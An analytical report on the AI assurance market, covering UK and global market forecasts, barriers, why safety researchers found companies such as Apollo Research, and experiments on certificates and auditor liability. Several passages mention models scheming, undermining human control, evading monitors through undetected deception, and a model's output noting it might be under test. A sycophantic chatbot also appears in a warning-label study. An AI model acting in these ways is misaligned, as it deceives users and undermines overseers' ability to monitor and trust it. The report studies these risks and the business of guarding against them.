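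The lower figure, £6.53 billion, is from Frontier Economics. Its summary of the work, *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, explains that the market would reach that size if it kept growing at the rate of the past five years, even if many of the current barriers persisted. The minister's foreword to the DSIT study instead describes it as a level the market could pass "if action is taken". Anyone who read only the foreword would think that reaching £6.53 billion depended on new policy, when the figure is an extension of the existing trend.

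The higher forecast, that the market could exceed £18.8 billion "if barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed", comes from the ministerial foreword to the 2025 roadmap, which gives no source or method for it. Others have since repeated the number, including Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026), who cite the roadmap for it in *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*.

The £12 billion difference thus seems to come from an assumption about AI itself. DSIT calls assurance a derivative product, meaning that companies buy more of it as they use more AI. A forecast of the assurance market is therefore subject to all the uncertainty in forecasts of AI, which is considerable. For example, DSIT cites a prediction that the UK's AI market will pass $1 trillion by 2035, alongside an estimate that the global market was worth $184 billion in 2024.

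Reaching £18.8 billion would take growth of about 30 per cent a year for eleven years. The market would then be nearly five times the size of the UK's established cyber security assurance market, which the DSIT foreword values at almost £4 billion. It would also exceed the 2024 GVA of the UK's entire AI sector, which the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* puts at £11.8 billion. The forecast is still possible, since the AI sector had doubled in a year, but nobody can check its assumptions without a published method.

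### The $276 billion forecast

The largest forecast in circulation is that the world market for "AI assurance technology" will grow from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030. *Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024), a briefing that urges the UK government to support the industry, attributes these figures to modelling by Juniper Ventures.

Juniper has a financial interest in the market it forecasts. According to DNV, a certification company that has committed $2.5 million to Juniper's second fund, Juniper is a venture capital firm that invests only in AI assurance. It launched its first fund in 2024, the year the forecast came out. This does not make the forecast wrong, but readers often meet it without knowing where it came from. Several publications cite figures or claims that all trace back to Juniper's model. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* attributes the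 forecast to an independent market study, Karner and colleagues cite it from *Assuring growth*, and DSIT's statement that assurance will become a "multi-billion-dollar industry" links to it.

Much of the total depends on what Juniper includes. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways explain that Juniper's definition covers technologies that are at an early stage or do not exist yet, such as monitoring mechanisms built into chips and AI systems that research how to align other AI systems. They acknowledge that most of these technologies still need research before anyone can use them at scale. The forecast therefore assumes that these technologies will be developed and that customers will pay for them.

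Juniper's forecast also requires the market to more than double every year, growing from $1.6 billion to $276 billion in seven years. At a steady rate, it would have reached about $15 billion in 2026. Gartner (2026), a research firm, has a narrower forecast for products that secure AI systems: almost $4.8 billion in 2027, up 68.7 per cent on 2026. This implies about $2.8 billion in 2026. Gartner leaves out much of what Juniper counts, so both could be right, but only if the rest of Juniper's market is several times larger than its security part.

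Another firm, Dell'Oro Group, expects sales of AI systems security to grow from almost nothing to nearly $8 billion by 2030, according to ISE Magazine's *New Report Projects $8 Billion Opportunity for AI Systems Security by 2030*. That would be 2 per cent of the $400 billion that the article says companies could be spending on AI by then. If Juniper is right, spending on assurance would equal 69 per cent of the same total. Some of Juniper's customers would be AI developers and governments, whose spending may fall outside the $400 billion, but 69 per cent is still hard to believe.

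| Forecast | What it covers | Who produced it | Growth it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| £6.53 billion GVA in 2035 | AI assurance in the UK | Frontier Economics | 18% a year from 2024 |
| £18.8 billion GVA in 2035 | AI assurance in the UK | UK government, method unpublished | 30% a year from 2024 |
| $276 billion in 2030 | AI assurance technology worldwide, including some not yet invented | Juniper Ventures | 108% a year from 2023 |
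| $7.7 billion in 2028 | Products for securing AI | Gartner | 64% a year from 2026 |
| Nearly $8 billion in 2030 | AI systems security | Dell'Oro Group | Starts from almost nothing |

These figures cannot safely be combined. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways estimate that British companies could earn £18 billion a year by 2030. They assume that these companies would take 8.5 per cent of Juniper's world market, the same share the UK had of the cyber security market in 2022. (This is revenue, whereas the roadmap's £18.8 billion is GVA in 2035.) But Frontier's £1.01 billion for the UK is about $1.3 billion, already around 80 per cent of Juniper's figure for the whole world. Frontier and Juniper must be measuring different things, so a British share of one is a poor guide to the other.

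### What holds the market back

Frontier concludes that both supply and demand are below their potential. DSIT estimates the gap between suppliers' current revenue and customers' potential spending at £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion. The upper figure is almost five times the lower one, so the economists are much surer that the gap exists than of its size.

Frontier Economics attributes the gap to four market failures: information asymmetries, positive externalities, uncertainty about the AI market, and coordination failure. It derived these from economic theory and the characteristics of the market, and DSIT's surveys and interviews provide some evidence on each.

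Only 44 per cent of the business leaders surveyed felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems comply with existing UK regulations, and a poor understanding of assurance was one of the biggest obstacles. These findings confirm that buyers know little, but they do not establish the information asymmetry that a market for lemons requires, in which sellers know more than buyers.

*Positive externalities* are benefits to outsiders, such as the bank's customers. Consumers could make companies consider these benefits by avoiding companies that neglect safety. However, DSIT found that the public worries about only a limited range of risks, so deployers cannot learn from consumers' purchases which other risks matter.

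*Uncertainty about the AI market* makes it risky to invest in checks that new rules or technology could make obsolete. In the survey, 43 per cent of firms reported a limited understanding of AI regulation both in the UK and abroad. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways argue that start-ups cannot set research priorities without knowing what regulators will require.

*Coordination failure* means that everyone would gain from a common approach but no single company can bring it about. People in the vehicle industry talk about "trustworthy AI", recruiters about "ethical AI" and banks about "AI risk management". A supplier may therefore have to describe the same test in three ways, and a buyer may not realise that two suppliers are offering the same thing. In the survey, 31 per cent of respondents cited the lack of international standard terms as a barrier.

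The UK government's roadmap identifies four barriers for third-party suppliers: quality, skills, access to information and innovation. It relies on the economic analysis, commissioned research and roundtables with suppliers, regulators and other experts, so most of its evidence is what people in the trade reported.

The roadmap says the quality of services is hard to judge, partly because technical standards are still developing. None of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance comes from an organisation accredited by UKAS. This is one reason the government favours building a profession with certified practitioners. DSIT's earlier study reported that 38 per cent of the AI governance tools assessed by the World Privacy Forum "mention, recommend, or incorporate" problematic metrics. The roadmap overstates the Forum's finding when it warns that as many as 38 per cent of AI governance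 tools may use metrics that could cause harm. A tool that mentions a bad metric does not necessarily use it, and the tools assessed may not be typical of those on sale.

The evidence on skills is more direct. Suppliers, particularly small ones, told the government they struggle to find and keep suitable staff. An auditor may need to know machine learning, law and the customer's industry. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that firms mostly train AI auditors themselves, because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use.

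Auditors depend on customers for information. Some checks need only documents, while others require access to the model's inner workings. Customers may refuse access to protect commercial secrets, or may never have recorded what the auditor needs. They can also share too much and create a security risk. To address this, the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted a secure computing environment in which outsiders can evaluate a model without removing confidential information.

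The innovation barrier has the least evidence behind it. The roadmap says there are few forums for joint research and weak incentives to invest, but offers little support beyond examples of publicly funded projects. Suppliers and their allies agree that demand is weak. Partnership on AI's *Can assurance help build AI systems that we can trust* reports that 52 per cent of people at a workshop in Glasgow named low demand as one of the biggest gaps in the field. People who attend assurance workshops are likely to think the world needs more assurance, but they are also well placed to know how hard it is to sell.

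### What buyers know and how they choose

DSIT's survey shows which kinds of check business leaders had heard of:

| Type of check | Familiar to |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 98% |
| Performance testing | 94% |
| Compliance audit | 94% |
| Bias audit | 62% |
| Conformity assessment | 61% |
| Model card (a summary of a model's purpose and limits) | 37% |
| Red teaming | 35% |

The best-known checks are those that companies already used before AI. Almost everyone in business has heard of a risk assessment, so we can learn little about AI from the 98 per cent figure. Only about one in three knew of red teaming. These percentages measure familiarity rather than purchases.

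Karner and colleagues give a better picture of how organisations choose. Between August and October 2025, they held 15 interviews with government officials and suppliers in UK defence, national security and policing. Government buyers struggled to judge the quality of suppliers and to work out which kind of assurance they needed, so they often adapted their own procedures. Some officials assumed that any AI system they bought would already have gone through assurance.

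In-house skills made a large difference to how much buyers relied on outside suppliers. Intelligence agencies had built up their own staff and bought outside tools only for specialised tasks. The armed forces had fewer experts, and several interviewees called outside help critical. Police forces tended to return to the same few companies, which already had security clearance and a record in the sector.

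Grigg's theory predicts that buyers will choose familiar names when nobody knows what works. There is a simpler explanation for the police, who cannot describe sensitive operations to the whole market and need time to clear a new supplier. In either case, a new company with a better product will find it hard to win customers. Short contracts make this harder still, because a supplier cannot be sure that its work will continue past a pilot.

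Members of the public in DSIT's focus groups also looked for shortcuts, such as familiar brands, word of mouth and quality marks. DSIT rightly concludes that these can be an effective way to build trust. However, if a product does not work, people who trust it are worse off than people who are suspicious of it.

Neither study measured whether the products work, and asking buyers would not settle it, since they often cannot tell.

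### Where the money goes

Most of the spending that analysts have measured goes to security. Gartner estimates that spending on protecting AI systems will total $2.8 billion in 2026, and attributes the growth to companies' need to deal with new vulnerabilities and cyberattacks. Dell'Oro counts nearly 60 vendors, and ISE Magazine describes the monitoring and control of running systems as the main area of competition. Large vendors are also entering the market through acquisitions, as in the Fortinet and Cisco deals.

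Compliance is the other attraction. The Financial Times' *Big Four Firms Race to Develop Audits for AI Products* (2025) reports that the four largest accounting firms are developing audits for AI, though a representative of one admitted that none was ready to give complete assurance of an AI model. Models change over time and do not always respond the same way to the same situation. The article also notes that some of what firms currently sell as assurance is only light-touch advice.

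Much less money is visible for severe risks. The UK's £11 million (about $15 million) fund for assuring highly capable AI is roughly 0.5% of what Gartner expects customers to spend on securing AI in 2026. This comparison understates the total effort on severe risks because it leaves out donations, other governments and the work AI developers do themselves, but it is a reasonable guide to what customers will pay for. The business leaders DSIT interviewed worried mainly about physical, economic and psychological harm that could damage a company's reputation.

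Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways had proposed spending more, with £10 million for research grants and £50 million for prizes and other payments that depend on results. One suggestion was a £10 million prize for a way to let outside auditors verify facts about a model, such as whether its training data contained sensitive information, without seeing the data. Unlike a grant, a prize pays only for a method that works, so the government would need someone able to test whether an entry had succeeded.

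## First-hand accounts: why safety researchers start companies or decline to

Customers spend little on reducing severe AI risks, yet some of the researchers most worried about those risks have started companies. Others considered it and decided not to. Many have explained their reasons on public forums, where other researchers dispute them. These posts are good evidence of motives but weak evidence of results. The writers are often raising money, hiring or defending a decision they have already made, and people who quietly drop an idea seldom write about it.

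### Hobbhahn's case for "AGI safety products"

Marius Hobbhahn is chief executive of Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models *scheme*, or covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. Hobbhahn's *The case for AGI safety products* (2026), which accompanied Apollo's announcement that it was becoming a company, defines these products as ones that make artificial general intelligence (AGI) meaningfully safer and also make a profit. Hobbhahn uses AGI to mean systems that can automate AI safety research, for instance by running projects that would take a human expert six months or more.

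The first of Hobbhahn's four arguments is that what customers want is now close enough to what reduces extreme risks. This assumes that tools built for today's models will still be useful for AGI, which they will be if AGI turns out to be a scaled-up version of current systems, and that solutions to everyday problems also help with severe ones. For example, companies already buy access controls to keep out intruders and dishonest staff, and the same controls would hinder an AI system working against its owner. Hobbhahn accepts that anyone who thinks AGI safety mainly needs theoretical breakthroughs should reject the argument.

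The carry-over is probably weaker for monitoring than for access controls. A company can usually confirm that a password leaked and then check whether its monitor caught the leak, but it can't do the same when an AI system successfully deceives people, because nobody knows the deception happened.

Hobbhahn's second argument is that the market could become large. IT security is about 5–10 per cent of the IT market, and AI safety could reach a similar share as AI takes over more of the economy. Hobbhahn allows that the share could be much smaller if AI is easy to align. Companies and governments have more influence than non-profits in most fields, so it matters that some of the leading safety companies care about extreme risks. However, businesses buy IT security mainly to avoid their own losses, so the comparison is a poor guide to spending on severe risks.

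The third argument is that automated safety research needs capital. Hobbhahn expected that researchers could spend $10–100 million on computing for such work in 2026 or 2027, and guessed that venture capitalists move faster than donors.

Finally, Hobbhahn argues that the profit motive alone will not get the safety work done. Companies interested only in profit would arrive years later and struggle to hire people who understand the risks. They would also tend to react to failures, which is too late if the first failure is a catastrophe.

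The first and last arguments are in tension. If safety pays well, ordinary companies will supply it, and if it pays badly, a mission-driven company will face pressure to sell something else. Hobbhahn's case is strongest while demand can support a company but is still too uncertain to attract many competitors. For security software, that period may already be ending, since large vendors are entering the market through acquisitions.

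Hobbhahn concludes that AGI safety products are a good idea "if and only if" the incentives to sell them also improve safety. Otherwise, a company gets "pulled sideways" toward more profitable work. It might start by selling safety evaluations to AI developers, who then ask for tests of their models' abilities and for training environments, the simulated tasks on which models learn new skills. These pay better, and the founders can tell themselves that the extra revenue will fund more safety work. Hobbhahn worries about this motivated reasoning. He considers monitoring the most promising product but wrote that nobody had yet verified this in practice.

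### How Apollo became a company

Apollo Research had paying customers before it was a company. It reports that the UK's AI Safety Institute hired it to develop tests for deception. It also had substantial grants, including $2,178,700 for general support, according to Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support*. But in December 2024 it was still looking for donors who would commit seven-figure sums over the long term, and its leaders were spending much of their time on fundraising (Apollo Research, 2024).

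In January 2026 Apollo left its fiscal sponsor, a charity that gave it legal status and handled its money. It became a *public benefit corporation* (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. Apollo says demand for its work was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a non-profit (Apollo Research, 2026). The new company bought the non-profit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuer. The venture firm 50Y led its first investment round. Other investors included Juniper Ventures, which produced the $276 billion market forecast, and the Safe AI Fund (SAIF). Donors still pay for some of Apollo's research and its governance work.

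To protect its mission, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission before other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo was the first to hold it. Apollo will reserve a second seat if the board grows to six. The arrangement ensures that someone raises objections, but the mission directors would be a minority on either board and could be outvoted.

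Readers of Hobbhahn's post disagreed about whether the legal form matters. One argued that the head of an ordinary company can already defend unprofitable decisions as good for the business in the long run, and that PBCs are slightly worse for investors. Someone from Fulcrum Research, another safety start-up, replied that no early investor had cared that it was a PBC. Later investors may care more, though, because the pressure for profit usually grows as a company raises more money.

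### The wider case for founders

Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up programme Y Combinator, founded SAIF. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston argues that safety makes progress possible, as in aviation, where billions of people board aeroplanes without worrying because decades of work have made flying safe. Ralston has a financial interest in this view, but concedes that the gravest dangers, including existential threats from misaligned systems, "are unlikely to yield to purely profit-driven solutions". Ralston has put money into companies through SAIF, and is also listed as a donor by the non-profit METR.

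Another common argument for starting a company is scale. *Consider starting a for-profit company instead*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that running a non-profit on more than $30 million a year is extremely difficult, while a budget of that size is not unusual for a company. It adds that charitable donors already spend their money fairly well, so redirecting investors' money towards good causes does more good.

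Ryan Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* blames the field's culture for its shortage of founders. Kidd, who helps to run the MATS training programme for AI safety researchers, argues that research brings higher status, better pay and easier access to advisers than founding an organisation. The people most worried about AI also tend to be cautious and interested in theory, so they are less likely to start companies. Each year, applications to MATS from mentors more than double and those from would-be fellows grow by 80 per cent, but the research talent it deploys grows by only 25 per cent. Kidd thinks new organisations could absorb more of these people.

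Kidd admits to a conflict of interest and to "a lot of hot takes with less substantiation than I'd like". The figures suggest that the field has more applicants than places, but they do not show that companies are better than charities. Many of the successful founders Kidd names run non-profits, so this is an argument for starting organisations of any kind.

### Programmes that help researchers start companies

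Several programmes now offer researchers money, advice and introductions to possible co-founders and investors. Kidd recommends Catalyze Impact, Seldon Lab, Halcyon Futures, the Constellation Incubator, 50Y's 5050 and Entrepreneur First's def/acc, and credits Halcyon with helping to launch AIUC.

A programme can also influence what kind of organisation a researcher founds. Luthien, then a non-profit, decided to become a public benefit corporation partly because Seldon Lab accepts only for-profit organisations. It also found grants too slow for a market where coding agents were spreading quickly, and it was still waiting for the US tax authority to decide whether donations to it were tax-deductible.

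Hobbhahn would prefer researchers to find out first whether their work can become a product. A funder would pay for six months of exploration, and the money would then become an investment if the researcher started a company or a donation if the researcher started a non-profit. This would remove one reason to choose between the two too early. Funders who profit only from companies would still have a reason to encourage researchers to start one.

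### The reasons for staying out

Kat Woods, who advises people on careers in AI safety, recommends trying a non-profit first. Woods argues in *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org?* that customers distort an organisation's priorities massively and donors only slightly, because donors usually want to improve the world too. Customers want their own problems solved, so they will pay for an AI system that works reliably, whether or not it is any less likely to contribute to a disaster.

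A reader with long experience of charities replied that many never make any difference to the problem they work on. Charities' results are hard to measure and their funding cycles are annual, whereas a company's customers respond quickly. Woods answered that companies learn from this feedback to make things that sell. This is a problem for credence goods such as monitors, because customers notice needless interruptions but not missed dangers.

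Apollo Research faces this problem with Watcher, its monitor for coding agents. Apollo's *Watcher is now self-serve* promises that the monitor will interrupt "only when it matters" and cites a survey in which 80 per cent of developers said they bypass their organisation's AI code security policies. Convenience matters because a monitor protects nobody if people switch it off. But customers' complaints will mostly help Apollo reduce interruptions, so it needs its own tests to find out what Watcher misses.

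Rebecca Gorman, a co-founder of the start-up Aligned AI, gave a more modest defence of selling safety. Engineers buy design software because they want their bridges to stand up, and Gorman expects companies to buy safer AI because accidents lead to legal settlements and bad publicity. This reasoning applies to harms that a company expects to pay for.

A second worry is that safety products speed up the deployment of AI. One reader of Hobbhahn's post, who was considering building monitors, feared that they would mainly make AI more useful to businesses. The reader suggested asking whether an AI company that cared about safety only as far as it made money would build the same thing. Someone on Apollo's side replied that monitors might well make commercial AI more effective but were unlikely to advance the most capable models, on which hundreds of people already work full time. The reader then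 pointed out that more commercial use makes those models more profitable to develop.

Supporters of safety start-ups sometimes see the same effect as an advantage, because developers have more reason to invest in safety if it makes AI more valuable. A co-author of *There should be more alignment-driven startups* estimated that voluntary restraint slows progress in AI capabilities by at most 5 per cent while probably halving progress in safety. These numbers are guesses, but the main disagreement is about the size of the slowdown. Someone who thinks unreliability does a lot to slow dangerous AI should be wary of monitors, but there is little reason to hold monitors back if developers will press ahead anyway.

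Only a few developers of advanced models could buy some products. Hobbhahn lists this among the ways a company can be diverted from its goals, since it may have to turn to ordinary businesses to grow. Apollo's answer is to start with companies that lead in developing or using AI agents and adapt its tools for a wider market later. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s product vision* (2026) describes a plan to move from monitoring single agents to teams of agents and eventually whole "AI agent companies".

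But developers can also build safety tools themselves. Apollo's Watcher checks the actions of Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and both developers have their own systems for deciding which actions to allow. Apollo has tested both systems for weaknesses, which gives it useful expertise, but it also has a commercial interest in the results because those systems compete with Watcher. Start-ups can also lose their purpose when the underlying models improve. *Retrospective lessons from the failed alignment startup* attributes its founders' failure to rapid advances in language models, along with the usual difficulties of start-ups.

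Some research has no customers, and Hobbhahn thinks theoretical work and most AI governance work should stay in non-profits or in small teams that do not have to make a profit. Grants exist for such work. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, for example, announced $7.5 million for The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute created. People often object that grants are slow and come from only a few donors. That was a problem for Apollo and Luthien, but starting a company would not help a researcher who has nothing to sell.

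The remaining objection is that founders may promise more than the science can deliver and damage their reputations. In the 2023 discussion *Why Is No One Trying To Align Profit Incentives With Alignment Research?*, a researcher described spending three months exploring a company that would explain the inner workings of customers' models. The researcher had needed 24 days of focused work to understand a single-layer model. An investment firm and Y Combinator both thought the idea was too early, and potential customers seemed to consider it useful but not essential. The researcher decided to keep doing research. Another participant was sceptical of any company that claims it can evaluate a technology nobody fully understands.

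A company can reply by publishing the limits of its work, as Apollo Research sometimes does. When it tested Google DeepMind's Argon model in 2026, it found less misbehaviour than in earlier models. But Argon's output also mentioned more often that the model might be in a test, so Apollo was less confident in the result. Apollo is less careful in its advertising for Watcher, where it mentions checks against its own datasets and then tells customers, "You can have confidence in your guardrails."

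### Three organisations in 2026

METR, Apollo and AIUC all assess AI systems, but they have chosen different ways of paying for it.

METR's founder, Barnes, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR turns down AI companies' money because part of its job is to judge developers' arguments that their models are safe. The choice is expensive because METR competes with those developers for staff. Even so, METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. This is evidence against the claim that non-profits cannot grow beyond $30 million a year, although the commitments may cover several years and few charities are as well known to donors as METR.

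| | METR | Apollo Research | AIUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Non-profit | Public benefit corporation | Venture-backed start-up |
| What it offers | Evaluations and risk assessments | Watcher, evaluations and policy advice | A standard, audits and insurance |
| Who uses it | Developers of advanced models and the European AI Office | Teams that use coding agents, AI developers and governments | Companies that build or deploy AI agents, such as ElevenLabs |
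| Where the money comes from | Donations and a small European contract, plus free use of developers' models | Investors and some donations | Sales and investors, including SAIF |

Hobbhahn's definition of an AGI safety product requires it to make a profit, and Apollo has not yet shown that Watcher does. The basic version is free, and teams that want to run it on their own computers have to contact Apollo. *Apollo Research is hiring across Watcher product engineering* reports that "many organizations" use Watcher but gives no number.

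So far, though, customers do not seem to have pulled Apollo away from severe risks. In October 2026, Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring* announced that the company would test fewer monitoring systems from outside and focus on *embedded evaluations*, in which its staff work inside a developer. Six of them are spending four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine human control. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* promises two public reports and says Apollo has the right to explain what its findings can and cannot establish. But Apollo has been a company for less than a year, so investors have had little time to grow impatient.

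### Do scientific credentials matter?

No study shows whether researchers with stronger scientific records are more likely to start safety companies, or whether their products work better. Hobbhahn believes expertise matters a great deal, because a company focused only on profit would struggle to find a substitute for years of experience in AGI safety. Kidd names many founders who also do research, but a list of successful founders omits researchers who failed or never tried. The researcher who decided against starting an interpretability company had a doctorate in robotics, so credentials do not always lead people to start one.

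Expertise may also matter more for some parts of the work than for others. Apollo says in its advertisement for Watcher engineers that applicants do not need a formal background in AI safety. That makes sense if the company's researchers decide what the product should detect and its engineers build it. To find out whether founders' credentials predict product quality, someone would have to run the same independent tests on products from founders with and without research records. Predicting who becomes a founder would require following a group of researchers over several years, including those who stay in their jobs.

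## Controlled experiments on buyers, sellers and auditors

Surveys and founders' accounts describe a market in which many influences act at once, whereas an experiment can change one and leave the rest alone. Three experiments bear closely on AI safety products, although none involved such products. In one, people chose between good and bad AI systems. In another, students traded services whose quality the buyers could not judge. The third changed how factories in India hired and paid their pollution auditors.

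### Choosing between good and bad AI systems

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, built a small market for lemons out of simulated AI systems. They recruited 330 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each participant made 30 decisions: ten on whether a mark on the skin was cancerous, ten on whether to approve a loan and ten on whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about 10 pence, whether it came from the participant or the AI. Participants learned immediately whether the answer was right, then saw a new set of ten systems.

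Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and bad ones 15 per cent. The researchers expected, based on earlier studies, that people working alone would be right about 55 per cent of the time.

Six groups of 50 people each faced a version of this market in which three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. Half of the groups saw only the systems' names. The other half also saw an accuracy score for each system, which the researchers call *partial disclosure*. A low score always meant a bad system, but a third of the bad systems had high scores, much as a real product can do well on a benchmark and badly in use. A seventh group, of 30 people, faced nine bad systems with *full disclosure*, meaning they also saw the quality of the data behind each system, which was enough to identify the good one with certainty.

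The benefit of the accuracy score depends on how common bad systems are. The middle columns of this table follow from the accuracy rates above, and the last column gives the gain the researchers measured.

| Bad systems out of ten | Chance that a random system is right | Chance that a random high-scoring system is right | Measured gain from showing scores, per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 36 coins |
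| 6 | 45% | 65% | 24 coins |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 8 coins (not statistically significant) |

When six systems are bad, someone who picks blindly does worse than someone who works alone, while someone who picks by score does better. When nine are bad, they include three of the four high-scoring systems, so even someone who reads the scores carefully should usually work alone.

Without scores, participants overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and 30 rounds of immediate feedback did little to correct them. Across the groups with and without scores, people handed over fewer decisions when more systems were bad, but they adjusted too little. They handed over about 60 per cent of decisions when three systems were bad, 48 per cent when six were and 33 per cent when nine were.

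Showing the scores changed which AI systems people picked, but not how often they used one. This made up for nearly two thirds of what participants lost when the number of bad systems doubled from three in ten to six. Without scores, the doubling reduced earnings by about 39 coins per ten decisions. People who saw scores and faced six bad systems earned about 14 coins less than people who faced three without scores. Erlei and colleagues say the scores were enough to offset the doubling, but their regression shows only a partial offset.

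Participants given full disclosure could see which system was right 90 per cent of the time, yet they handed over only 57.7 per cent of their decisions. This cost them an average of 147 coins, nearly a fifth of the 810 they could have expected from handing over everything. The researchers suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI as possible explanations, but they did not test them, and the group was small.

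Economic theories of why good products go unsold mostly assume that buyers will buy a product they know is worth its price. These participants often turned the product down even though it was free. A guardrail maker with excellent and credible test results may still lose sales because a bank prefers its own staff.

Corporate buyers differ from the participants, who earned about £4.40 for 25 minutes' work. A bank can give the decision to specialists and spend weeks on a trial, so it should read an accuracy score more carefully. But it also gets much worse feedback, because it may wait years for an attack that tests its guardrail. The participants learned little even though they found out after every decision whether they had been right.

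The experiment also made disclosure easier than it is in practice. Prices were fixed, the scores cost nothing to produce, and sellers could not influence the scores. Real sellers could tune a bad product to do well on the test used for the label.

### Certificates and warning labels

Other recent experiments suggest people may pay little attention to a label even when it carries good information. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people on Prolific to imagine investing inherited money through an online bank. Some had an automated adviser with no information about its quality, some had one that a reliable agency had certified as unbiased, and some had one with a mathematical proof that it would respect their investment preferences. A comparison group had a certified human adviser.

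A proof of this kind covers every possible input, so it is much stronger evidence than a certificate, provided it proves the right property. The researchers expected trust and investment to rise from no information to certificate to proof, but found almost no effect on either. The median investment was about 30 per cent higher with the proof, but they report this only as a descriptive difference. Participants' trust changed substantially once they learned whether the investment had succeeded or failed, although a single outcome is weak evidence of an adviser's quality.

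This is a problem for the idea that certificates signal quality, because a seller can recover the cost of strong evidence only if buyers pay more for it than for weak evidence or none. However, the money was imaginary, and participants had only a short description to go on. Earlier findings also conflict. Tausch and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which AI certification labels had no effect on trust, but also research in which seals on shopping websites increased it.

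They also cite a survey in which around 71 per cent of investors who had used automated advisers called certification very important when looking for a financial adviser. People may say they value certificates when surveyed but overlook them when choosing, so the focus groups in which members of the British public told DSIT that they look for quality marks should be treated with caution.

Warnings seem to change opinions more than behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to tell users what they want to hear. Participants saw no label, a notice that they were talking to an AI system, a warning that it was sycophantic, or a warning that also described the effects of sycophancy.

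The plain notice made no detectable difference. Both warnings made people trust the chatbot less and say they were less likely to return to it, but these effects were small (0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations). The warnings had only a limited effect on how much the chatbot's advice swayed people. A bank that puts a warning on its own chatbot may therefore make customers more sceptical of it without protecting them much from bad answers.

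### What keeps sellers honest

Buyers' options are limited when sellers can cheat. Dulleck and colleagues studied sellers' behavior by having 936 students play buyers and sellers for real money over 16 rounds.

Each buyer had a problem that needed either a quick job or a thorough one, with equal probability, and did not know which. Solving the problem was worth 10 to the buyer. The quick job cost the seller 2 and the thorough one 6. A thorough job always solved the problem, but a quick one did so only for buyers who needed a quick job. Sellers posted a price for each job and learned what a buyer needed only after the buyer had agreed to trade. Anyone who did not trade received 1.6 for the round.

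The researchers tested the market under all 16 combinations of four conditions. Under *liability*, sellers had to do enough to solve the buyer's problem. Under *verifiability*, they had to charge for the job they had actually done. With *reputation*, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before. With *competition*, buyers could choose among four sellers.

| Conditions | Buyers who traded | Buyers needing a thorough job who got a quick one | Share of possible gains achieved |
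|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| Liability | 82% | Impossible | 84% |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 27% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| Liability and competition | 99% | Impossible | 92% |

The market kept going without any of the four conditions, although standard theory predicted no trade. This was partly because 27 per cent of sellers did adequate work in every round, though no rule required it. Buyers still earned only 1.00 a round on average, less than they would have earned by staying out.

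Theory also predicted that liability or verifiability alone would produce all the possible gains. Liability came close, but verifiability achieved nothing. Verifiability works only when prices give the seller the same profit on both jobs, such as 6 and 10, and only about 4 per cent of price offers did so. The most common prices were 6 and 8, which look fair because they split the gains equally if the seller is honest. But they give the seller a profit of 4 on the quick job and only 2 on the thorough one. An AI auditor who charges nearly the same for a document review as for weeks of testing has the same incentive to do the quicker job, even if the invoice itemises the work.

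Reputation brought in more buyers but did not make sellers do better work. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that it may have made buyers too trusting. Buyers knew only their own history with a seller, and those who needed the quick job could not discover that the seller would have cheated them on the thorough one. The researchers contrast this with earlier experiments in which buyers always discovered cheating and reputation helped a lot. Public ratings may also work better than buyers' own experience, since a field experiment by Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter found that online ratings improved outcomes for customers.

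Competition lowered prices by about two units and increased trade, but had no clear effect on honesty. Combined with liability, it gave buyers an excellent deal, but sellers earned only 1.23 a round on average, less than the 1.6 they would have received for staying out. In a real market, some sellers would eventually leave or try to cut costs in ways the liability rule did not cover.

A later experiment found the same difference between liability and verifiability. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) used the same values and costs in markets with one-time encounters. When people played both sides, liability made the market more efficient but verifiability did not. When language models played both sides without liability, no trade succeeded, because the sellers set aggressive prices and the buyers did not trust them.

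In another version, human sellers could let a language model set prices and choose the work, and could also choose the model's aim. The two most popular aims were the seller's own profit and the total gain to buyer and seller. When buyers could see the aim, sellers who had chosen the total gain won most of the business, and the market worked very well even without liability. This benefit disappeared when the aim was hidden. Erlei regards showing buyers the aim as a new way for sellers to prove good intentions. But the experiment guaranteed that the stated aim was the real one, which somebody would have to check outside the laboratory.

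Liability in the laboratory was also much stronger than any legal rule, because the software prevented sellers from doing too little. Nobody had to detect a failure, prove its cause or go to court. Dulleck and colleagues acknowledge that strict liability is hard to impose in practice, because a court may be unable to verify the result, which may also depend partly on the customer. Both difficulties apply to a guardrail, whose seller could blame a failure on how the bank had set it up. The rise in trade from 45 to 82 per cent therefore shows what perfect enforcement could achieve.

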